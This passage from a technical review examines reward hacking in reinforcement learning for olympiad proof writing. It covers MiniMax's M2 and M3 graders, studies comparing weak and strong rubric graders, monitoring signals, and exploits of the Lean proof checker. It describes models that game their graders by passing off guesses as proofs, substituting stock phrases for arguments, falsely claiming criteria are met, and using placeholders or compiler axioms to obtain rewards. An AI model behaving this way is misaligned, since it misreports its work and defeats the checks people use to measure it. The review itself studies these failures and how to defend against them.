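In another check, Chen and colleagues took 30 proofs from steps 200 to 250 with near-perfect training scores and had an "expert judge" rescore them. The judge rated 5 correct (17%), 15 partially correct and 10 incorrect. The proofs' mean score was 0.99 in training but 0.55 from the judge. With only 30 proofs, the share of such proofs that the judge would rate correct could be anywhere from about 6% to 35%, but even 35% is very low for proofs with almost perfect training scores.

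Accounts differ on whether the judge was a person. The podcast episode *How MiniMax Turned a Reward-Hacking Disaster Into Olympiad Gold* (2026) calls it an independent human expert, but the paper's wording suggests that it was a model. Chen and colleagues say that they "prompted" the judge with the problem, the reference solution and the rubric, and they summarise its "structured response", though they don't name a model. Two of the four verdicts in the paper's appendix contain elementary mistakes, which also suggests that the judge was a model.

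### A tiling problem without its figure

One of the four proofs answered a problem that had no answer as the model received it, because the training data omitted the figure showing the tile's shape. The problem, from a collection of Chinese olympiad problems, asks whether copies of a tile made of four unit squares can cover a 2004 × 2006 floor, and a 2005 × 2006 floor, so that the same number of tiles lies over every unit square.

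The model noticed that the figure was missing, assumed a 2 × 2 tile, and answered yes for the first floor and no for the second. It guessed that the problem's author wanted two different answers, and rejected a straight 1 × 4 tile because it claimed that tile would work on every floor. It dismissed the other shapes by saying that it had checked them "via dual-colorings and system analysis", but showed no analysis. The training grader gave this proof 1.0 and the judge gave it 0.1.

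The claim about the straight tile is false. If the floor is coloured diagonally in four repeating colours, every straight tile covers one square of each colour. So if the same number of tiles lies over every square, the floor must have equally many squares of each colour. A 2005 × 2006 floor doesn't, so the straight tile fails there. It works on the 2004 × 2006 floor because 2004 is a multiple of 4. The straight tile therefore gives the same two answers as the square one, which invalidates the model's reason for choosing the square tile. The judge called the elimination of other shapes hand-wavy but did not find this error.

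No valid proof of a problem like this exists without the figure, so the model can earn a reward only when the grader accepts a guess as a proof, and training on the problem can only teach the model to pass off guesses as proofs.

### The claim about the number 9

Another proof is for a problem from the 2010 All-Russian Olympiad. A positive integer n is "unlucky" if it can't be written as (x² − 1)/(y² − 1) with integers x and y greater than 1. In AoPS's *2010 All-Russian Olympiad* (2019), the task is to determine whether there are finitely or infinitely many unlucky numbers, but in Chen and colleagues' shortened version it is to find all of them.

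The model answered "infinitely many" and claimed that every odd square from 9 upwards is unlucky. At the decisive point, it wrote that substituting and simplifying "leads to contradictions", but it didn't derive any. The training grader again gave 1.0 and the judge gave 0.1.

The judge was right to reject the proof, but one of its reasons was the false claim that 9 equals (5² − 1)/(2² − 1) and so isn't unlucky. That fraction is 24/3, which is 8. Chen and colleagues repeat the mistake in their discussion when they say that checking 9 would have immediately shown the answer to be wrong. Агаханов, Белов-Канель and colleagues (2010) prove in the contest's official booklet, *Материалы для проведения заключительного этапа XXXVI Всероссийской математической олимпиады школьников*, that the square of every odd prime is unlucky. So 9 is unlucky, and the model's final answer was correct.

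The real error concerns larger squares. Not every odd square is unlucky, since 225 = 15² = (26² − 1)/(2² − 1). The official proof includes the step that the model replaced with "simplifying." If n = p² for an odd prime p, then p²(y² − 1) = (x − 1)(x + 1). Only one of the factors x − 1 and x + 1 can be divisible by p, so that factor must be divisible by p². Then y² lies strictly between two consecutive squares, which is impossible. This argument fails for 15 because 25 and 9 can divide different factors. For x = 26, 25 divides x − 1 and 9 divides x + 1.

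The judge made a worse mistake on Problem 5 of the 2010 IMO, which asks whether certain moves of coins between six boxes can leave exactly 2010^(2010^2010) coins in the last box and none in the others. The answer is yes. Zantema (2011), who proposed the problem, gives a solution in *A problem from IMO 2010*. He builds up far more coins than necessary in the fourth box, discards the surplus one coin at a time, then doubles what is left twice. The model also answered yes, but its argument proved nothing. The judge said the answer was no, relying on the claim that 2⁵ leaves a remainder of −1 on division by 2011, although 2⁵ is 32. Chen and colleagues also give the answer as no.

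Both proofs deserved to fail, so the M2 grader was still too lenient despite the judge's errors. But those errors make the split of 17%, 50% and 33% a rough estimate. In both cases the judge marked a correct final answer as wrong, so it may have put some partially correct proofs in the lowest group.

### Weak and strong graders in a controlled experiment

MiniMax has not published a parallel M2 run with a better grader, so the case can't show how much the grader's quality mattered. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. For each subject, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, once with a weak grader and once with a strong one, and kept everything else the same. The grader marked each response against a list of weighted criteria, and the reward was the weighted share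 it marked as met.

The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses but had no influence on training. On responses from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

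Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the weighted share of criteria the training grader had just started to credit that all three panel members rejected. If a model newly earned credit for 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejected 40 of them, the share would be 40%.

| Subject and training grader | Share of new credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak grader | rose from 39% to 65% |
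| Science, weak grader | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong grader | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong grader | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader kept most of its improvement to the end. Larger proof writers would not necessarily be safer, since the rate again climbed by about 25 points when the researchers repeated the weak-grader medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

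This was hard to predict from a fixed test. On criteria that human experts had labelled, GPT-4o-mini had an F1, averaged over passes and fails, of 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, compared with 80.2 and 80.1 for GPT-OSS-120B. That difference of four to six points on fixed responses became a large difference once a model was training against the grader. This supports Chen and colleagues' main lesson from M2, that a grader's score on a static benchmark doesn't show how reliably it will grade during training.

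The weak grader's errors in this study resemble those of the M2 grader. Mahmoud and colleagues used models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into types. In 36% of cases, the response met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, the grader credited something that the response had never stated, or had stated without the required support. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea in place of the right one. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. A phrase like "it can be shown" would satisfy a grader that fills in missing content.

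The stronger grader did not fix every problem, because the criteria were incomplete. In the medical run with the strong grader, a panel using the criteria preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of the questions. When judging overall quality without the criteria, the same panel preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4%. The trained model's responses covered more ground but were less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded content that a response should include, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.

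Marking schemes for proofs also mainly reward expected content. Their deductions and zero-credit items help, but cover only mistakes the writer foresaw. No one in MiniMax's run could have written a deduction for every way to skip a step. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once and relied on a panel of models, so the exact rates are less certain than the contrast between the graders.

### When a higher reward means fewer correct answers

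The M2 proofs scored better as training continued, but the model may have written fewer correct ones. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when this happens with a pass/fail grader that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, means training on automatic checks.

Let p be the share of all proofs that the grader accepts, and q the share of accepted proofs that are wrong. The average reward is p, and the share of all proofs that are correct is p(1 − q). Suppose the grader at first accepts 40% of proofs and 30% of those are wrong, so 28% of all proofs are correct. Later in training, it accepts 60%, but 60% of those are wrong. The average reward has risen by half, while the share of correct proofs has fallen to 24%.

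At any point in training, the share of correct answers is falling if

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

The right side is the gain in correct answers from accepting more answers. The left side is the loss from a larger share of accepted answers being wrong. At the start of the example, a rise of one percentage point in acceptances gives a gain of 0.7 points, so the loss is larger if q rises by more than 0.7 / 0.4, or 1.75 points.

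Moya and colleagues identify two forces that change q. First, wrong accepted answers contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common. The second force can raise or lower q. A change that makes correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones may raise the likelihood of wrong accepted answers even more. In M2, fuller, tidier write-ups could have had this effect if they helped correct proofs a little and flawed proofs a lot.

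The published M2 figures don't show whether correctness fell. The rise from 2.9% to 8.0% measures growth in badly wrong proofs with high scores, and the 30 audited proofs estimate q at only one stage of training. Chen and colleagues report neither a comparable audit of early proofs nor the number of correct proofs at the start and end. They conclude that the model was not really improving. That may be right, but the figures would also fit a small improvement alongside a much larger rise in scores.

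### Why training logs are not enough

Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect wrong acceptances from the training record alone, however complete it is. Two cases can have the same model, grader and scores, even though every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Training then runs the same way in both and leaves the same record, so an alarm based only on that record must go off equally often in both.

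Measurements of length and layout can't prove on their own that a proof writer is exploiting its grader, because a writer that was really improving might also produce longer proofs with clearer headings. Such changes are useful warnings only because researchers already know that a heading doesn't make an argument valid. An independent grader adds information about correctness if its mistakes differ from the training grader's.

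A small experiment by Moya and colleagues shows that a model can earn high reward while giving mostly wrong answers. A model with half a billion parameters had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct.

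The researchers then gave the training procedure the true label of each accepted answer and added a correction that pushed the model away from wrong ones. They designed the correction to preserve the reward's growth as far as possible, so that correct answers would replace the wrong ones. The model got 97.2% of the answers right, and 95.2% when the procedure had labels for only a random quarter of the accepted answers.

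This correction would be much harder to apply to proofs. In the experiment, one easy trick accounted for the wrong answers, and the labels were always right. A proof writer can exploit a grader in many ways, and labelling a proof takes an expert, who will sometimes miss an error. But the result suggests that a team doesn't have to check every proof to keep a model from learning to exploit the grader.

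### Warning signs for a training team

The most direct warning is a widening gap between the training grader's scores and those of a stronger grader not used in training. A constant gap may only mean that one grader is more generous. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures the gap every 20 training steps on unfamiliar test questions, using a stronger grader from a different model family. It also tracks the share of criteria that the training grader marks as met and the stronger grader rejects.

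*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a similar check on mathematics problems, done a year earlier. Researchers sampled 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and compared the training reward with GPT-4o's judgement. One grader with 1.5 billion parameters accepted outputs that were just a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long meaningless text. Anyone who read a few of these outputs would have noticed the problem, but the M2 proofs looked respectable, so a team would have had to check their mathematics.

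Changes in form are cheaper to monitor because they need no second grader. MiniMax organised its signals into a dashboard, and Chen and colleagues list nine:

- the gap between training and evaluation scores;
- an abnormal split of scores into two clusters;
- the length of the proofs and of the hidden reasoning;
- the difference in scores between proof problems and other problems;
- the share of proofs with the same structure;
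- the share with the same opening;
- how often the model corrects itself in its reasoning with words like "Wait";
- how often it uses phrases that stand in for an argument;
- a combined hacking score.

They recommend watching these continuously and together, because reward hacking in M2 developed gradually. They give no alarm thresholds, so another team would have to find its own from a run it trusts.

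Too many perfect scores are another sign. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a run in which, at step 600, all eight responses got full marks on 41.2% of the prompts. When every response to a prompt gets full marks, the model can learn only from other parts of the reward, such as length penalties. In the same run, the model increasingly claimed that it had met the criteria when the requested derivation was missing, and the grader could still give high scores. The researchers regraded the responses, telling the grader to ignore such claims and to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. A proof grader could be required to quote the lines that establish each checkpoint, which would make it harder to give credit for "it can be shown".

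Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that can be computed without an outside grader. They have the model write responses with the grading criteria in view, then measure how much less probable those responses are under the same model when it can't see the criteria. This difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four of their main runs, it closely tracked the panel's score (correlations from 0.91 to 0.97), and its best value came within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak graders' own rewards did not show when to stop training. The method may transfer poorly to proofs, because a marking scheme often reveals the solution, and a model could write a good proof when shown the scheme but be unable to find one without it.

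Teams can also test their methods for detecting reward hacking before they need them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a test bed that plants known biases in a grader so that researchers can see when a model starts to exploit them. It also includes an automatic detector for open-ended responses. Because researchers know which bias they planted, they can check whether a detector is responding to that bias.

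Human auditors are the check least likely to share a model's blind spots, but they need to read enough proofs. To reliably detect a fall from 80% to 60% in the share of accepted proofs that are correct, a team would need to read about 80 accepted proofs at each of two checkpoints. An audit of 30 proofs, like MiniMax's, is enough to expose a grader that is wrong most of the time, but would often miss the early stages of the decline.

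## MiniMax-M3: a grader built to reject when in doubt

After the M2 run, MiniMax rebuilt its grader so that wrong proofs would seldom earn high scores, even if that meant rejecting more correct ones. The new grader supplied the reward when the company trained M3 to write proofs. DeepSeek had trained its own grader, but MiniMax's earlier models were too weak at judging proofs for the company to do the same. Chen and colleagues therefore used leading outside models and kept the grader fixed throughout training.

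### Four layers

Every proof goes through four layers of checks, which respond to what went wrong in M2:

| Layer | What it does | M2 exploit it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based filter | Gives 0 to empty or overlong proofs, repeated boilerplate, and outputs whose hidden reasoning never ends | Excess length, broken formatting |
| Rewriting | Has a strong model remove fixed openings, step headings and verification sections | Templates, and phrasings that one grader favours |
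| Three graders | Two grade against a marking scheme, and one looks for errors without it | Phrases that stand in for an argument |
| Minimum | Makes the lowest of the three scores the reward | Wrong proofs that fool only some graders |

The filter saves compute because it runs before any grader, but it would have missed many of the problems in M2. Chen and colleagues present one M2 proof as an example of excess length, yet it had 5,255 characters, about half the average at the end of that run. A length limit low enough to reject it would probably have rejected many sound proofs too.

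Rewriting a proof before grading can remove template features such as "We are given" or a "Verification" heading, so that the proof writer gains nothing by adding them. But the rewriting model may also change the mathematics. In the flawed proof that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every odd n, it could correct "since k is even" to "since k or k + 1 is even", and the graders would then pass a proof that the proof writer never wrote. Chen and colleagues don't report checking for this. They did see a related problem in the search they later built around M3, where a grader could fill in missing steps and credit the proof with them. They told that grader to separate what is written in the proof from what it had inferred, and they count this among the changes that helped most.

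MiniMax's three graders differ in which of two models they use and which of two kinds of instructions they follow. A marking scheme makes scores steadier because it lists the intermediate results that matter. But a proof can mention every result on the list and still leave out the arguments, as the M2 proofs did. The grader without a scheme has to find the errors itself.

The reward is the minimum score, so the harshest grader decides it whenever graders disagree. If the scores are 7, 7 and 2, the reward is 2, whereas an average would give 5.3 and a majority vote would pass the proof.

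### The arithmetic of the minimum

Chen and colleagues prioritize a low false-acceptance rate over average accuracy because training reinforces wrong proofs that score well. These goals can conflict. Suppose three graders each accept 10% of wrong proofs and reject 10% of correct ones, their mistakes are independent, and a proof passes only if all three accept it. A wrong proof then passes with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%, but a correct proof passes with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%, so the false-rejection rate rises from 10% to about 27%.

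On a test set with equal numbers of correct and wrong proofs, accuracy would fall from 90% to 86%. Yet the three graders together would make a far better reward. The table shows 2,000 proofs, of which 100 are correct:

| | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 90 | 190 | 32% |
| Three graders, independent mistakes | 73 | 2 | 97% |
| Three graders, 6% of wrong proofs fool all of them | 73 | 114 | 39% |
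| Three graders that accept exactly the same wrong proofs | 73 | 190 | 28% |

In the third row, each grader accepts 10% of wrong proofs, but 6% of wrong proofs contain a flaw that every grader misses. Taking the minimum therefore lowers false acceptance only to 6% rather than 0.1%. In the fourth row, the graders share all their false acceptances but make false rejections independently, so the minimum is worse than a single grader.

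The third row is probably closest to the truth. It implies a correlation of 0.57 between any two graders' false acceptances. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. The models were picking the better of two responses rather than grading proofs, so the match is only a rough guide. Evidence from mathematics also suggests that model judges share errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to competition problems fooled at least six of eight model judges. In Kong and colleagues' test, 15% of the wrong proofs passed all eight judgements.

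Using models from two companies may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between leading models and small open models was much lower (0.07), but a small model would be a poor addition to M3's panel because its baseless objections would count as much as a strong grader's sound ones.

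Changing what the grader has to do may work better. *Theoria* (2026) compared two judges that read an argument whole with a method that checks it as a series of small rewrites. At least one of the three went wrong on 15 problems, but all three went wrong on only two of them. The numbers are small, but they suggest M3's grader without a marking scheme may add more than a second model with the same instructions would.

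### What rejecting on any objection gains and costs

The best outside support for taking the minimum comes from Huang and colleagues, whose pessimistic verification rejects a proof if any reading finds an error. In the simplest version, the same model reads the whole proof several times. On 300 human-graded olympiad solutions, this version kept improving with more readings, while a majority vote over the same number of readings hardly changed the result.

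Their explanation is that a single reading is unlikely to find a subtle error, so a majority of readings will usually miss it. Suppose each reading has a 30% chance of finding a flaw, independently of the others. Among twelve readings, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 98.6%, but the chance that at least seven do is only 3.9%, so a majority vote would almost always pass the proof.

Huang and colleagues also used the rule to help Gemini 3 Pro solve the 2025 IMO problems, revising each solution until it passed. They marked the solutions themselves, out of 42:

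| Method | Score | Tokens (weighted by price) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 13 | 129,000 |
| Revision, with twelve readings of the whole proof | 17 | 1,310,000 |
| Revision, with readings of the whole proof and then of smaller parts | 22 | 985,000 |

The gain was uneven. Problem 3 went from 0 to 6 or 7, while Problem 5 fell from 6 to 4 with both kinds of checking. This was one run on six problems, and it tested the rule as a filter on finished work, so it doesn't show what happens when a model trains against the rule for hundreds of steps.

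In training, a false rejection can do more harm than discarding one candidate. If a group of attempts contains two correct proofs, a single grader with a 10% false-rejection rate rejects exactly one of them 18% of the time. Taking the minimum score from three such graders raises this to about 40%. In those groups, training reinforces one correct proof and pushes the model away from the other. Unusual proofs are probably most at risk, because if one grader applies its marking scheme literally to a proof that takes another route, that grader's low score stands regardless of the other two scores.

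Making a voting rule stricter or more lenient only trades one kind of error for the other. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* shows that checking each objection before acting on it can reduce both. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader and false rejections limited to 5%, voting caught 38% of the wrong solutions in a set of Putnam problems, while checking each objection caught 70%. On research-level problems, voting caught 36% and checking caught 58%. DeepSeek's meta-verification is similar, but M3's grader has no step that checks whether the harshest score is based on a real error.

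### Dropping groups with nearly equal scores

M3's reward is a score from 0 to 7 instead of a pass or fail, so the model can learn from a group of attempts even if none is fully correct. But GRPO's formula can turn small random differences in the scores into strong training signals.

MiniMax therefore ignores any group whose scores have a standard deviation below a threshold, which it hasn't published. If the threshold were 1 point, a group with scores of 6, 5, 5 and 5 (standard deviation 0.43) would be ignored, and one with scores of 7, 0, 0 and 0 (3.03) would count in full.

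The filter also discards real differences when they are small. A complete proof might score 7 and three nearly complete ones 6 each, and the model would learn nothing from the step that completed the proof. The filter doesn't help with a lone false acceptance either. If a wrong proof gets 7 and the other three get 0, the gap between scores is as large as possible, so the group always passes.

M3's filter may do more about errors that affect a whole group. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) finds that one grader's errors on attempts at the same problem tend to be correlated, and suggests that the grader may often be right about every attempt in a group or wrong about every one. Adding graders to a majority vote doesn't address this. But if the grader wrongly accepts every attempt, the scores are all alike and M3's filter drops the group.

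The training algorithm is CISPO, MiniMax's variant of GRPO, which uses the same advantages but limits updates differently. During training, the model's probability for a word can drift far from what it was when the model wrote the attempt. The usual clipping can then drop that word from the update, and in a long proof it could drop many. CISPO keeps the word but caps its weight.

### A critic that has to name the error

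The external graders took from a few seconds to tens of seconds per proof, which was too slow and expensive for a search that grades many proofs of each problem. MiniMax therefore trained a copy of M3 to act as a critic, using the critiques the external graders had written during proof training. For each proof, MiniMax kept the critique with the lowest score.

The critic has to analyse the proof, list its errors, and give one of four verdicts: no errors, minor gaps, has errors or fundamentally wrong. Chen and colleagues avoided training it to predict a score because a model can learn which proofs look bad without finding out what is wrong with them. The reward is

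R = 0.7 × R_error + 0.3 × R_verdict

A strong outside model sets R_error by comparing the critic's list of errors with the saved one. It gives half of the credit for pointing to the right place and half for describing the right kind of failure. R_verdict is 1 if the critic's verdict matches the one in the saved critique, 0.5 if it is a neighbouring verdict, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the saved critique of the flawed odd-number proof objects that step 3 wrongly assumes k is even, with the verdict "has errors". The critic could then earn:

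| Critic's objection and verdict | Right place | Right description | R_verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 is false; has errors | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1.00 |
| Step 3 needs more explanation; minor gaps | Yes | No | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Step 2 is false; has errors | No | No | 1 | 0.30 |
| None; no errors | No | No | 0 | 0 |

DeepSeek's grader would get no reward for the third critique, because its reward multiplies the two parts instead of adding them. M3's critic loses credit for its explanation if it misses an error, whereas DeepSeek's meta-verification does not penalise missed errors.

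However, both the list of errors and the verdict come from other models, so the critic learns to miss the errors they miss and to raise the false objections they raise. If the harshest of the three graders invented an objection, the critic earns the full reward only by repeating it. Always choosing the lowest score makes such objections more common in the training data than picking a grader at random would.

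MiniMax also trained M3 to repair proofs. The proof writer received a flawed proof and its critique, wrote several corrected versions, and trained on the ones that passed the grader. In their paper, Chen and colleagues say they kept only repairs graded "no errors", but in their blog post they say they also accepted "minor gaps". They then merged the proof writer, the critic and the repairer into the released model.

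### The MaxProof search

MaxProof, the search that gives the paper its title, uses M3 in all these roles:

1. M3 writes 32 proofs of the problem and grades each four times. A proof's score is the lowest of the four grades. M3 also writes a short summary of each proof's approach and main fault.
2. The program picks the four highest-scoring proofs that don't already have full marks, skipping any that share a long opening with one already picked.
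3. M3 revises each of the four in two ways. One version repairs the errors in the critique and keeps the rest, and the other tries a different route. The summaries of the other proofs show M3 which ideas have already failed.
4. M3 grades the eight new proofs, and they join the pool. The cycle repeats for up to ten rounds, or until two proofs have full marks.
5. The four best proofs enter a knockout tournament. For each pair, M3 votes three times on which proof is more correct.

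A full run produces at most 112 proofs and 448 grades, a tiny fraction of what DeepSeek's search can use with its 64 critiques per proof. Waiting for two perfect scores guards against a single false acceptance, but less than it seems to, because the same model grades both proofs and they may share an error it can't detect.

### Results

Without the search, M3 scored 67.4% on IMO-ProofBench, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. GPT-5.5 scored 90.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 75.7%. The search raised M3's score from 27 to 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO, and from 26 to 36 on the 2026 USAMO. Chen and colleagues had removed both contests from the training data, along with near-duplicates of their problems.

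The scores for each problem show where the gains came from:

| Problem | Best of the first 32 proofs | Best proof in the final pool | Proof chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| IMO 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| IMO 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| IMO 4 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| IMO 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| IMO 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **IMO total** | **24** | **35** | **35** |
| USAMO 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| USAMO 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| USAMO 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
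| USAMO 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| USAMO 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| USAMO 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| **USAMO total** | **36** | **40** | **36** |

On the IMO problems, revision was essential, since it added 11 points to the best proofs in the pool. On the USAMO problems, the first 32 proofs already included ones worth 36 points in total. Revision improved only Problem 2, and the tournament then passed over the better proof. (The paper's notes on USAMO Problem 6 contradict the table, saying that the search reached full marks only in the fourth round.)

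Experts reviewed the chosen solutions and agreed that all nine with full marks were complete and correct. The solutions are inelegant. On the easier IMO problems, M3 relied on exhaustive case analysis, and the chosen proofs of Problems 1, 4 and 5 came from rounds 7, 10 and 7. Chen and colleagues attribute this style to the reward, because a model trained against the harshest of three graders learns to write the arguments that are easiest to defend.

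### Where the search failed

The proof of USAMO Problem 3 stayed at 6 because it received a 7 in one judgement and a 6 in another. Chen and colleagues describe this as a disagreement over whether one step was sufficiently justified. But the deduction looks fair, because the long coordinate calculation contains two algebra errors, each silently corrected in the next line. One line has −1 where −1/2 belongs, and another loses a factor of 2.

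The grading was not always strict, however. The solution to IMO Problem 1 got full marks although it claims that any three collinear points among six given points lie on x + y = 4. This is false, since (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3) are also collinear. The error is harmless because the argument only needs such lines to be of a certain type, and the vertical line x = 1 is of that type too.

On USAMO Problem 2, a revision in the eighth round produced a proof worth 6, but the tournament chose one worth 2, which Chen and colleagues say M3 preferred for its style. The chosen proof depends on an elementary error. It infers a > c from a > b and b ≤ c, which fails when a = 3, b = 2 and c = 5. The M2 proofs exploited the same kind of judgement by style, and the tournament does not take a proof's lowest grade into account. Letting a proof win only if its lowest grade was at least as high as its rival's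 might have avoided this loss.

M3 found no useful approach to IMO Problem 6, which is to find the minimum number of rectangular tiles needed to cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The chosen solution rearranges the rows and columns to put all the uncovered squares on the diagonal. It wrongly assumes that this doesn't affect the number of tiles, when moving a row can cut a tile in two. The grader correctly rejected M3's attempts, and the best score stayed at 0 for all ten rounds.

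### What MiniMax has not measured

Chen and colleagues publish no audit of the M3 training run like the one that exposed M2, and that is the most important missing evidence. The nine correct contest solutions are encouraging, but if one in ten solutions with full marks were wrong, nine in a row would still be correct about 39% of the time. The search and the tournament had also selected these solutions, so they are weak evidence of which proofs the external graders rewarded during training.

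MiniMax also did not test the layers separately. Between M2 and M3 it changed the filter, the rewriting, the number of graders, the rule for combining scores and the choice of groups to learn from. Rewriting alone might have prevented most of the drift in style, or the third grader might have made little difference. Other laboratories deciding whether to use a grader that noticeably slows training therefore cannot tell which parts they need.

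The search results are a single reported score per contest, without repeated runs or a comparison with simple sampling. Chen and colleagues assert that 32 independent attempts would raise the score by far less than 10 points, but their table suggests otherwise for the USAMO, where a perfect judge could have scored 36 points by choosing among the first 32 proofs. A fair test would have M3 write 112 independent proofs and choose among them with the same grades and tournament. The IMO figures also need explaining, because the best of the first 32 proofs total 24 points, fewer than the 27 reported for a single attempt.

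The search's grader may have been given a reference solution, which could affect both contest scores. The instructions that Chen and colleagues print for it include a space for one, but their algorithm gives the grader only the problem and the proof. They don't say what went into that space during the tests. If it was the official solution, the search had help that would not be available on a new problem.

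## Lean: machine-checked proof as the alternative reward

MiniMax and DeepSeek built their graders to accept fewer wrong proofs, but the graders can still accept some because they are language models reading prose. A laboratory can instead have the model write its proofs in a formal language, so that an ordinary program can check each step. Researchers usually use Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant.

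### What the kernel checks

A Lean theorem has a statement and a proof, separated by the sign `:=`. Here are two attempts at a theorem:

```
theorem sum_a : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
theorem sum_b : 2 + 2 = 5 := rfl
```

The proof `rfl`, short for reflexivity, works when both sides of an equation compute to the same value. Lean accepts the first line because 2 + 2 computes to 4, and it rejects the second with an error.

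Lean's kernel determines whether a proof is valid. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms, which are complete derivations in Lean's basic logic. People and models seldom write long proof terms by hand. Instead, they write commands called tactics, such as `ring` for algebraic identities, which build the term. Because the kernel checks the finished term, a bug in a tactic can't make Lean accept an invalid proof.

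The flawed proof that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every odd n uses "since k is even" at the decisive step. In Lean, the writer would have to supply a proof that k is even, and none exists, because k can be 1. Headings, a verification section or the phrase "it can be shown" can't fill the gap. The tricks that MiniMax's M2 model learned would therefore earn no reward, since comments never reach the kernel.

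A language-model grader's precision falls as correct proofs become rarer. The Lean kernel's precision does not, provided that the proof depends on nothing improper, such as an added axiom, and that the formal statement matches the problem. Both conditions sometimes fail in practice.

### Placeholders, extra axioms and kernel bugs

Lean has a keyword, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof so that people can work on a long argument in pieces. Code containing it compiles with a warning, and Lean records that the theorem depends on an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can be used to prove any statement. A training setup that only checked whether the code compiled would give full reward to a proof consisting only of `sorry`.

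The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard ones. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) ran the command on every compiled proof from three small models across four benchmarks. Some of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's apparent successes on PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems stated in Lean, depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom Lean uses to stand in for a missing proof. The two other models, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a distilled version of Kimina-Prover, had no such cases. If compilation alone had been the training reward, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B would have learned to produce more of these incomplete proofs.

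Another route uses the tactic `native_decide`, which settles a question by running compiled code and adds an axiom that the result is correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains how the security company used it to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. For a one-character slice of a text at an extremely large position, Lean's logical definition returned an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. These results contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, and `#print axioms` lists the extra axiom. A training team can therefore block both routes by allowing only the three standard axioms.

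A bug in the kernel is more serious, and one surfaced in July 2026. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof", with no `sorry`, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated data definitions, so code that sent such a definition straight to the kernel could get a false theorem accepted. He and his colleagues pushed a fix one hour after receiving a minimal example. The false proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of a second, unrelated bug.

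*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that now ship with Lean. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it accepts only consistent theorems, relative to the usual set theory. It checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds. Joachim Breitner, who supervised its construction, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug without being told to. Reinforcement learning is a harder test than ordinary use, because it would reinforce an exploit that a model found by accident. But a team can require several kernels to accept each proof, and the kernels' bugs are far less correlated than the errors of three language models reading the same prose.

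### Statements that miss the problem

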